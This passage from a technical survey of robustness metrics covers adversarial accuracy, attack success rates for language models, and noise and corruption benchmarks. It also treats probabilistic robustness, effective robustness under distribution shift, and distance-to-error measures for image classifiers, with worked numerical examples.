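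Nobody knows the true probabilities for a perturbed photograph, so Pang and colleagues choose a D that obeys the triangle inequality. SCORE then differs from the usual error by at most a constant that depends on the data and not on the model, so training can minimise the usual error with this D. This makes training practical but does not give an evaluator a way to measure SCORE exactly.

It is also unclear how much of the trade-off the new definition explains. If perturbations within the standard budgets rarely change what an image shows, the two definitions should nearly agree, unless the probabilities shift while the most likely label stays the same. The leaderboard results, which use the usual definition, are modest. With the WideResNet-28-10 architecture and a million synthetic images, the network of Pang and colleagues has 88.61% clean and 61.04% adversarial accuracy, compared with 87.33%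 and 60.73% for a 2021 network with the same architecture and number of synthetic images. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, their network's clean accuracy is about half a percentage point higher than that of its 2021 counterpart, but its adversarial accuracy is nearly a point lower.

### Success rates for language models

An attack on a language model that answers questions is usually an attempt to get an answer the model should refuse to give. There is often no original input to stay close to, since two requests can have the same meaning but hardly any words in common. Evaluators can measure a distance in some narrower tasks, such as the altered programming tasks in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*. In general, though, they have no norm or ε and report an attack success rate on a chosen set of prompts.

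The number of attempts then has much the same role as the budget. Suppose model P gives a harmful answer to 10% of the prompts every time and never to the others, while model Q has a 1% chance of doing so on every attempt at every prompt. If one harmful answer counts as a success for that prompt, the expected rates are:

| Attempts per prompt | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
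| 100 | 10% | 63% |

Q's failure rate is a tenth of the other model's with one attempt but six times as high with a hundred. The rate for one attempt is not enough to predict the rate for many, which also depends on whether the failures are spread over all the prompts or concentrated in a few.

The choice of prompts also affects the measured success rate. If an attack succeeds on 20% of requests about one subject and 2% about another, its success rate is 11% on an even mix but 18.2% if nine tenths of the prompts are about the first subject. Small prompt sets also make the estimate less certain. If an attack fails on all of 100 randomly chosen prompts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

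An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a written answer has to be judged harmful or harmless, often by another language model. The judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts at the same prompt. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and these mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 64% of prompts after 20 attempts each. A judge that flags only clearly harmful answers would make fewer of these mistakes but might miss answers that are harmful in less obvious ways.

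*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls for goals that researchers can measure more easily. Two attack success rates are comparable only if they come from the same prompts, number of attempts and judge, and from attacks of similar strength. Evaluators also need a counterpart to clean accuracy, such as the share of harmless requests that the model answers properly, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

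## Accuracy under noise, corruption and changed data

Some test-data-based metrics measure a model's performance without an attacker, under random noise, under corruptions such as fog or blur, or on newly collected data. The model that looks better on these metrics can differ from the one that looks better under attack, and a model's accuracy can even be higher than its clean accuracy.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each coordinate of the five test points. A point 0.2 from the boundary is then one standard deviation away, so it stays on the correct side 84% of the time. The same calculation for every point gives this table.

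| Point | Chance that A is right | Chance that B is right |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| (−0.4, −0.3) | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| (−1.0, −0.3) | over 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Expected accuracy | 82.5% | 93.3% |

The noise raises A's accuracy from 80% to about 82.5% and lowers B's from 100% to about 93%. Without noise, A misclassifies only the point (−0.1, 0.3), which is so close to the boundary that noise moves it to the correct side 31% of the time. This gain outweighs the losses at the other four points, which total 18 percentage points. B has no errors for the noise to correct, so it can only lose accuracy. Adversarial accuracy could not rise in this way, because an attacker can leave a misclassified input unchanged.

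The ranking also depends on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 1, A's expected accuracy is 65% and B's is 62%.

### Probabilistic robustness

A model's probabilistic robustness at an input x is the share of perturbations in a region around x that leave the model's decision unchanged. The evaluator has to state the region and how likely each perturbation in it is, for example uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel.

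This quantity can be averaged over all the inputs in a test set or only over those the model classifies correctly. In the example above, the noise leaves A's label unchanged 90.2% of the time over all five points and 95.4% of the time over the four that A classifies correctly. B's figure is 93.3% either way, so A is less robust than B by the first average and more robust by the second.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the second count in *PRBench*, arguing that consistently giving a wrong label is not meaningful robustness. They compared training methods across 229 models. The table shows three ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. The "stable" columns give the average probabilistic robustness of the correctly classified images. The "all images" columns are these values multiplied by clean accuracy, a calculation that leaves out the few errors that noise might correct.

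| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Stable, noise 0.03 | All images, noise 0.03 | Stable, noise 0.12 | All images, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | about 0% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 94.85% | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The stable columns support this, but adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. At a noise level of 0.03, the adversarially trained network is about nine percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. It is more accurate only under heavier noise.

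A stricter metric, ProbAcc, counts the inputs whose probabilistic robustness is at least 1 − t, where t is the tolerance for failure. With a tolerance of 10%, all of B's points pass, but only three of A's four correctly classified points do. At 5%, three of A's points still pass, but none of B's do. The choice of tolerance therefore affects ProbAcc as much as the choice of budget affects adversarial accuracy.

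For a neural network, evaluators estimate these probabilities by sampling. They draw n random perturbations, run the model on each one and count the unchanged labels. If the true share is p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For A at (0.2, 0.3), 1,000 samples give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. This formula does not contain the number of pixels, so sampling is no less precise for a large image than for a small one. (Randomised smoothing relies on the same kind of sampling, but uses the votes to build a new classifier.)

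Rare failures are harder to measure. If none of n samples changes the label, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million samples. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 estimator by Webb and colleagues that is useful for such cases, and later estimators that use the model's internals to reduce the work.

### Why random noise has to be so much larger

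The ordinary network in the table classifies most images correctly under noise of 0.03 but none under AutoAttack. A linear classifier with the score w·x + b shows how this can happen. Only the part of a perturbation that lies along w changes the score. An attacker puts the whole perturbation in that direction, so a length of ρ(x) is enough to reach the decision boundary.

Gaussian noise spreads over all directions. If it has a standard deviation of σ in each of d coordinates, its length is close to σ√d when d is large, but its component along w has a standard deviation of only σ. When σ = ρ(x), the boundary is one standard deviation away, and the noise crosses it about 16% of the time. The noise then has a length of about ρ(x)√d, so typical random noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to reach the boundary.

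If d is the number of input values, √d is 28 for a 784-pixel digit, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and about 388 for an ImageNet picture (150,528 values). Random noise ten times as long as the worst-case perturbation would change the digit's label only about once in 400 draws.

The comparison in the L∞ norm depends on the weights. An attacker who changes every coordinate by ε can change the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Uniform noise between −ε and ε changes the score randomly, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖/√3. If all d weights have the same size, the attacker's change is √(3d) times this standard deviation, or 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image. If one coordinate has all the weight, as in classifier A, the ratio is only √3, however many coordinates there are. Networks have curved boundaries, so these ratios are only a rough guide to their behaviour.

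Even a small error rate under noise can indicate that an error lies nearby. If a linear classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet picture when σ = 0.1, its decision boundary is only 0.23 from the picture, although the noise has a length of about 39. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* cites a related result by Gilmer and colleagues that, for some simple data sets, any classification error guarantees that adversarial perturbations of order 1/√d exist.

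### Noise tests for numerical predictions and tables

Many models predict a number, so there is no label to keep or lose. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how much noise increases the mean squared error. Their metric, θ, is the smallest value for which

P(mean squared error under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, θ is the 95th percentile of the error. A Monte Carlo procedure estimates θ by repeatedly adding fresh noise to the test set, and it requires only the model's outputs. For classifiers, Levene and Harris replace the squared error with the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the true label. The bound applies to the average error over the data set, so the error on an individual prediction can be much larger. It also does not cover deliberately chosen perturbations.

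A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against the noise level. Levene and Harris fit an S-shaped Gompertz function to each curve and look for its "knee", the point where the initial slow rise ends. They tested networks on five data sets, scaling the noise to each feature's standard deviation.

They also rank the five data sets with an index that rescales the height of each fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 and uses only the curve's shape. This seems to be a mistake, because it discards the size of the damage. The next table compares the index with the noise level at which θ reaches twice the original error when noise is added to every numeric feature.

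| Data set | Robustness index (higher is better) | Noise level at which the error doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Breast cancer | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Heart disease | 0.28 | above 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The two data sets with the highest index are the two whose error doubles soonest. The doubling point is easier to interpret than the index, but it can also mislead. The networks for those two data sets make predictions from a single feature and were tested on the same 31 examples used to train them, which tends to make the original error small and therefore easy to double. The heart-disease network looks very stable partly because 19 of its 28 input features are categorical, and the test does not change those.

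Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, developed a more detailed test for tables of data, such as a bank's credit records. For each row i, they make K perturbed copies and compare the prediction for each copy, ŷᵢₖ, with the original prediction, ŷᵢ. The root mean square change for the row is

rPPVᵢ = √(Σₖ(ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)²/K),

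and the average over all rows is the model's ArPPV, for which lower is better.

The main difficulty is choosing realistic perturbations. For numeric columns, the method adds Gaussian noise scaled to a small percentage of each column's standard deviation. The noise can have the same correlations as the data, so columns that usually rise together also do so in the perturbed copies. An adaptive version adds less noise where the data are dense and more where they are sparse. Columns of whole numbers need rounding, which removes any change smaller than 0.5, so Prakash R and colleagues increase the noise for those columns.

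The values in a column such as education level have no natural distance between them. The method defines the distance between two categories as the difference in their average outcome, scaled so that the largest difference in a column is 1. It then replaces a row's categories only with a nearby combination that occurs in the training data, which prevents impossible rows, such as a Sunday marked as a working day. The distance is still crude, since two very different groups of borrowers can have the same default rate.

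Prakash R and colleagues compared three models that predict credit-card defaults in Taiwan. With 5% correlated noise in the numeric columns only, ArPPV was 0.422 for a generalised linear model, 0.499 for a neural network and 0.521 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. All three were lower with independent noise, probably because changes to related columns partly cancelled out. When the test also changed the categories, the neural network became the least stable because it relied on them most.

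They nevertheless preferred XGBoost, which separated defaulters from non-defaulters best on both the original and the perturbed data. ArPPV alone would not have led them to that choice, because it ignores the true outcomes. For example, a model that predicts the same probability for everyone has a perfect ArPPV of zero. A high ArPPV can also be legitimate if a small change in some column really alters the risk, so they recommend examining the rows where predictions change most.

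### Corruption error and flip rate

Some changes to images are more complicated than adding noise to each pixel. The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, including motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Wang and colleagues note that such benchmarks are a common way to assess robustness to corruption.

Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who created the benchmark, divide the model's total error by that of AlexNet, an older network, because some corruptions are harder than others:

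CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

The ordinary version measures how often the model is wrong on corrupted images, and the relative version measures how much more often it is wrong on them than on clean images. The two can disagree, as in this made-up example with one corruption, where the errors are averages over the five severities.

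| Model | Clean error | Corrupted error | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| M | 36% | 68% | 85% | 80% |
| N | 20% | 64% | 80% | 110% |

N makes fewer errors than M on both clean and corrupted images, but its relative score is worse because it had more accuracy to lose. ResNet-50 shows the same pattern on the real benchmark. Its clean error is 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE is 76.7%, but its relative mCE is 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich infer that years of better architectures had barely improved corruption robustness in itself. Some later designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-50, with a similar clean error of 22.9%, had an mCE of 68.2% and a relative mCE of 88.6%.

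Ordinary corruption error seems more useful than relative corruption error for choosing a model. A useless classifier that gives every picture the same label has a relative error of zero, which is the best possible result unless corruption makes a model more accurate. Relative error is better for testing whether a design improves robustness or just accuracy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, but the baseline determines how much each corruption counts toward the mean corruption error (mCE). Suppose the baseline is AlexNet, with errors of 40% and 80% on two corruptions. A model with errors of 18% and 80% then has an mCE of 72.5%, which is better than the 75% of a model with errors of 30% and 60%. If the baseline error were 100% for both corruptions, the scores would be 49% and 45%, and the second model would have the better score.

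A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether predictions stay the same while a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

FP = (number of label changes between neighbouring frames) / (m(n − 1)).

For sequences of random noise, flip probability measures how often a model's label for a frame differs from its label for the clean first frame, since the noisy frames have no natural order. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate averages this over ten kinds of change. In sequences where the picture's scale changes, ResNet-18 changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

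The flip rate does not use true labels either. If the point (−0.1, 0.3) moves right across A's boundary, A's label changes from wrong to correct, and this still counts as a flip. In practice, stability and accuracy under corruption do not always improve together. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, made the VGG-19 network more accurate on corrupted images but less stable between frames.

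### Five properties of a metric for embeddings

Some models do not give labels at all. A vision foundation model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use to classify the image or estimate depth. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measure how far the embeddings of an image spread out when it undergoes one kind of edit at various strengths. All embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. The paper proposes five properties that a metric of this spread should have, with higher values meaning less robustness:

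1. It always lies between 0 and 1.
2. Allowing more perturbations never lowers it.
3. It is 0 if every perturbed image has the same embedding as the original.
4. It is 1 if the embeddings of some set of perturbed images add up to zero, as they do when they are spread evenly around the sphere.
5. Rotating all the embeddings together does not change it.

They test three metrics. The first is half the difference between 1 and the smallest cosine similarity between any two embeddings. The second is half the largest distance between any two embeddings. The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

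Only DivergenceRadius has all five properties. The first two metrics fail the fourth property when three embeddings are spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle of radius 1. These embeddings add up to zero, so the property requires a value of 1. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the first metric gives (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The second is always the square root of the first, so it gives 0.87. DivergenceRadius gives 1 because the smallest ball around the three points has the same radius as the circle.

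This difference has had little practical effect so far, because the experiments produced nothing close to the extreme case. Liu and colleagues evaluated six CLIP and DINO v2 models under nine kinds of edit and found the same broad patterns with both the cosine metric and DivergenceRadius. Vision transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size, but neither CLIP nor DINO v2 was better under every edit. With the same architecture, the average DivergenceRadius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINO v2 and 0.084 for CLIP, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINO v2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

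None of the five properties requires the embeddings to be useful. A model that gives every image the same embedding gets a perfect 0 on all three metrics. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy. Glass blur reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier from 68.4% to 59.0%, and defocus blur reduced that of a DINO v2 classifier from 86.6% to 82.2%. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as DivergenceRadius rose, and a straight line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy well on the other half. However, CLIP lost more accuracy under glass blur than under defocus blur, even though its DivergenceRadius was highest under defocus blur.

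### Effective robustness on natural data

All the tests described so far modify an existing input. Tests of natural distribution shift usually use two separate datasets instead, such as the ImageNet test set and ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce it. A model that is more accurate on the first dataset is usually more accurate on the second too, even if it is no more robust.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two effects:

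effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the shifted set expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. β comes from a straight line fitted to the results of 78 ordinary models, after converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)).

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models lose 0.5 on the logit scale, the expected accuracies on the shifted data are 70.8% and 84.5%. The first model therefore has an effective robustness of +4.2 points and the second has −8.5 points, although the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

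A model with high effective robustness may still not be worth using. Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data that a technique produces. On a test that scores each model on its worst frame from a short stretch of video, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, because the training had lowered their overall accuracy so much.

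Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques for improving robustness gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but the gains on newly collected test sets were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks, so a good mCE is weak evidence that a model will stay accurate on new photographs.

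The main challenge to this pessimistic view came from CLIP, which learns from images and their captions and can classify images without training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced it, reported that CLIP models reduced the accuracy gap on natural shifts by up to 75%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out training-set size as the cause, because adding more data of the same kind did not change effective robustness. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found no improvement over standard models on the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C.

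Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that much of the apparent gain comes from the metric. ImageNet is the natural standard test for models trained on ImageNet, but models trained on captioned web images do relatively badly on it. This lowers the accuracy expected of them on shifted data, so their actual accuracy looks impressive. When Shi and colleagues instead used a standard test drawn from the web images, the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

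Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once. For 14 models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. The prediction also became much more accurate, and the share of variation it explained on a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions rose from 22% to 98%. Some gains remained for models not used to fit the prediction, such as one group of downloaded LAION models whose advantage on renditions fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which companies often do not disclose.

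Later evidence also indicates that the content of the training data matters. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on different selections of LAION images. When tested on renditions and sketches, a model trained on natural images was much closer to an ImageNet model in effective robustness than one trained on renditions was. On natural photographs, the choice of training images made almost no difference. At least part of CLIP's advantage on sketches thus seems to come from similar pictures in its training data.

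*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests that training on language also improves accuracy on shifted data. Models trained on images and text took 14 of the top 15 places, and the best of them scored 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model trained on a large set of images alone. But these raw accuracies do not control for the kinds of pictures in each training set, so they cannot separate the effect of language from that of the images.

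According to *LAION-C* (2025), standard accuracy partly predicts performance on shifted data, but only direct tests measure it reliably. Such tests are becoming harder to build. Shi and colleagues point out that a collection of sketches may be a real shift for a model trained on ImageNet, but much less of one for a model trained on a large part of the web.

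## Distance to the nearest error

Adversarial accuracy depends on a budget that the evaluator has to choose. Perturbation-distance-based metrics mostly avoid this choice by summarising ρ(x), the distance to the nearest error, over the test set. These distances are known exactly for classifiers A and B, but for a neural network an attack supplies only an upper bound on each one. (CLEVER estimates the same distance from sampled gradients.)

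### The original problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for this distance as an optimisation problem. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, the task is to find the perturbation r that minimises

‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1. The smallest answer over all wrong labels is ρ(x).

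Solving this exactly is hard, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is high if the model gives label l a low probability. They repeated this with different values of c. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may fail to produce the label l, so the best choice is the largest c that still produces it. (The paper says the smallest, which seems to be a slip. Carlini and Wagner describe the search simply as one for the constant that gives the nearest adversarial example.) The method would be exact if the loss were convex, with no local minima to get stuck in. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

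A classifier can have a large average distance and still be inaccurate. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distance for six small digit classifiers, as a root mean square change per pixel, and found values from 0.058 to 0.14. A linear classifier with weights kept very small during training had the largest value, but it misclassified 20% of the test digits. A network with two hidden layers misclassified only 1.5%, with an average distance of 0.065.

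### Minimum-norm attacks and growing budgets

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two types. A fixed-budget attack, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), looks for the worst error within a given distance. A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest error at any distance.

A fixed-budget attack can also measure distance if the evaluator runs it with larger and larger budgets. McCoppin and colleagues describe this as the usual procedure, with PGD as the attack. Suppose the budget for A at (0.2, 0.3) grows in steps of 0.15. A budget of 0.15 leaves the label unchanged and one of 0.30 changes it, so the recorded distance is 0.30, which is 50% more than the true distance of 0.2. The evaluator can reduce this error by repeatedly halving the interval between the two budgets. Four halvings narrow it to less than 0.01.

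McCoppin and colleagues say that larger distances indicate a more robust classifier, but a few sentences later they call the average minimum distance "inversely related to robustness", presumably by mistake.

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. An attack's optimality score is 100% if its perturbations are always as small as the smallest found by any attack in the study. On CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm, the best minimum-norm attack scored 92.9%. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, also scored 92.9% once they added a search over perturbation budgets. The type of attack therefore seems to matter less than how well the attack searches.

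The quality of the code also matters. In the L1 norm, APGD's score fell from 90.9% to about 26% when Cinà and colleagues used another library's version. That version restarted the attack from five random points instead of one and used up its passes before reaching smaller budgets.

No attack scored 100% in any norm, so each one missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found. As with adversarial accuracy, evaluators can therefore run several attacks and keep the best result for each input, in this case the smallest distance. Suppose one attack finds distances of 0.2 and 0.8 for A's points (0.2, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3), and another finds 0.3 and 0.6. The two attacks average 0.5 and 0.45, but the smallest distances for each point average 0.4, the correct value.

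*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with a large pool of attacks in the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so the paper selects a few attacks and decides how many passes each one gets. Some need only 100 or 200, because running them longer rarely finds a smaller perturbation. In the L2 norm, a selection limited to 4,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The smallest distance found by any attack in the pool is still only an upper bound, since all the attacks could miss the nearest error.

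### DeepFool's average relative distance

DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, extends the exact formula for a straight boundary to curved ones. For a model with two labels, it works as follows:

1. Approximate the score near the current point by a linear function.
2. Move by the shortest route to where that linear function is zero.
3. Repeat from the new point until the label changes. To make sure that the result is past the boundary, lengthen the whole perturbation by 2%.

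With more than two labels, DeepFool moves towards the nearest of the approximated boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer than three rounds. But it stops as soon as the label changes and does not then shorten the perturbation. In the AttackBench tests on CIFAR-10, it was among the worst attacks, with optimality scores of 32% to 47%.

The robustness metric that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed divides each perturbation's length by the length of the input, then takes the average:

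average relative distance = (1/n) Σ ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂,

where n is the number of test inputs. Their rule measures the distance to any change of label, so A's misclassified point counts as 0.1. This gives 0.70 for A and 0.62 for B. Without the division, the averages would be 0.46 and 0.30, so dividing by the input's length removes most of A's advantage. A's largest distance belongs to the point farthest from the origin, where the division reduces it most.

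This also makes the metric depend on where the origin is. If we add 10 to every u and move A's boundary to u = 10, every point stays the same distance from the boundary, but A's average relative distance drops from 0.70 to 0.05. For images, the origin is an all-black image, so the same perturbation counts for less on a bright image than on a dark one.

Dividing by the input's length does not make distances comparable across data sets either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report average relative distances of 0.2 for a small network on handwritten digits, 0.03 for a similar network on CIFAR-10, and 0.002 to 0.003 for two networks on ImageNet. These differences partly reflect the data sets, not just the quality of the networks. Images of different digits differ greatly in many pixels, which leaves more room for a boundary between them, while ImageNet has many similar labels. Average distances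 are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same data set.

### Distances along random directions

Guo and colleagues define empirical boundary distance (EBD) using random directions instead of an optimised attack. The evaluator picks a set of these directions at right angles to each other and moves each input along every one until the model gets it wrong. EBD is the shortest of these distances for each input, averaged over all inputs.

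The result is almost always larger than ρ(x), because a random direction rarely follows the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the direction is at an angle θ to that route, the distance along it is ρ(x)/cos θ. For A at (0.2, 0.3), a diagonal direction gives 0.2/cos 45° = 0.28. In the plane, a search both ways along two perpendicular directions can't give a worse result than this.

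The difference is much greater for images. As with random noise, the typical distance to a flat boundary in a random direction is about √d times the shortest distance for an input with d values, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. By the same calculation, even the smallest distance found by trying 1,000 random directions would be about 17 times the shortest distance.

Szegedy and colleagues found a similar difference between random and optimised changes. Optimised perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel made one of their digit networks misclassify every image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and raising the standard deviation to 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images.

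Guo and colleagues report EBD as a root mean square, which divides the L2 length by √d. In the CIFAR-10 calculation, this turns 17 times the shortest distance into about 0.3 times that distance. An EBD reported this way can therefore look smaller than the L2 length of an optimised perturbation, even though the random perturbation is much longer.

Guo and colleagues recommend EBD for measuring robustness to random noise. It suits that purpose better than measuring robustness to attacks, though it fits neither exactly. Because EBD keeps only the shortest distance, its value depends on how many directions the evaluator tries, and it doesn't give the probability that noise of a given size causes an error.

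A second version, EBD-2, aims an iterative attack at each label in turn and counts the steps until the model makes an error. The count depends on the step size, so two values are comparable only if the evaluators used the same one. (A later section compares the results of both versions with adversarial accuracy.)

### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues proposed two statistics in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, both of which bring back a budget ε:

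adversarial frequency = P(ρ(x) ≤ ε),

adversarial severity = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε].

Frequency is the share of inputs that have an error within the budget ε. Severity is the average distance from those inputs to their nearest error. A smaller severity value means a worse model, because its errors are closer to the original inputs. The paper's wording is easy to misread because it uses "low severity" for errors nearly ε away, which have a high severity value.

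The table gives both statistics for A and B at a budget of 0.5, with three ways of counting the point that A misclassifies. Bastani and colleagues measure the distance to a change of label, as in the second row.

| Treatment of A's misclassified point | A's frequency | A's severity | B's frequency | B's severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of 0 | 60% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Distance to a change of label (0.1) | 60% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.30 |
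| Left out | 50% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 |

Model A has errors within the budget for fewer points, so it is better by frequency. If the misclassified point is assigned a distance of zero, A's errors are closer on average, so it is worse by severity. If that point is left out, the severities are equal. When misclassified points are included at distance zero, frequency equals one minus robust accuracy, so only severity adds information about distance.

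Severity can get worse when a model improves. Suppose retraining A increases one point's distance from 0.4 to 0.6 and changes nothing else. The frequency correctly falls from 60% to 40%. But the severity value also falls, from 0.20 to 0.10, which indicates a worse model, because the only distances still in the average are 0.2 and 0. The same thing may have happened in the experiments by Bastani and colleagues, where two rounds of extra training reduced a digit network's frequency from 7.15% to 5.03% but also lowered its severity value from 12.4 to 11.7 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255). They rightly treat frequency as the more important statistic and use severity to separate models with similar frequencies. Severity is undefined if no input has an error within the budget, as for B at 0.25.

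*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses "adversarial severity" in a second sense, to mean the average distance over all inputs, with no budget. By that definition, A's severity is 0.44 if the misclassified point counts as zero.

### Mean, median and minimum

Most distance metrics report the mean or median distance. The next table compares both with the minimum, which is the distance for the most vulnerable input.

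| Classifier | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, error counted as 0 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A, error left out | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A is better by the mean and median, but B is better by the minimum. Leaving out the misclassified point raises A's mean by a quarter, so a paper should state which inputs it averaged. Counting misclassified inputs as distance zero seems the better default, since otherwise misclassifying the most vulnerable inputs can raise a model's average.

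The mean is sensitive to a few very large distances. If A's farthest point were at u = −10 instead of −1, A's mean would rise from 0.44 to 2.24, although its other four points would be as easy to attack as before. The median would not change. As Cinà and colleagues point out, the median is also the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the inputs. But it does not measure how close the nearest errors are to the most vulnerable inputs. A model could have a median of 0.4 and still have errors within 0.01 of a third of its inputs.

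The minimum distance measures the worst case, but it depends on one input and is zero for any model that makes a mistake on clean data. It is therefore useless for most real networks unless the evaluator excludes the inputs they get wrong. A low percentile would depend less on any single input.

Failed attacks also make the mean unreliable. If an attack finds no error for some inputs, their distances are unknown and possibly large. Averaging only the successes makes the model look less robust than a complete set of results from the same attack would. The median can still be used if the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs and the evaluator ranks failures above every distance found. One attack in the AttackBench tests succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in the L2 norm, so its median was undefined.

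McCoppin and colleagues object that the distance to the nearest error is a poor guide to how well a model handles natural perturbations. Suppose two models both have their nearest errors at a distance of 0.3, but beyond that distance one fails on a few rare perturbations and the other fails on most of them. Both get the same score, although the first would work far better in bad weather.

### When a weak attack changes the comparison

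Upper bounds that are too high can still rank models correctly, for example if an attack overestimates every model's distances by the same percentage. In the Reluplex experiments described earlier, Carlini and colleagues compared an ordinary digit network with an adversarially trained one on 35 searches that finished for both. The proven minimum distance averaged 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the trained one, which is 4.2 times as large. The attack's averages were 0.042 and 0.18, each about 10% too high, but their ratio was 4.3, almost the same as the proven ratio.

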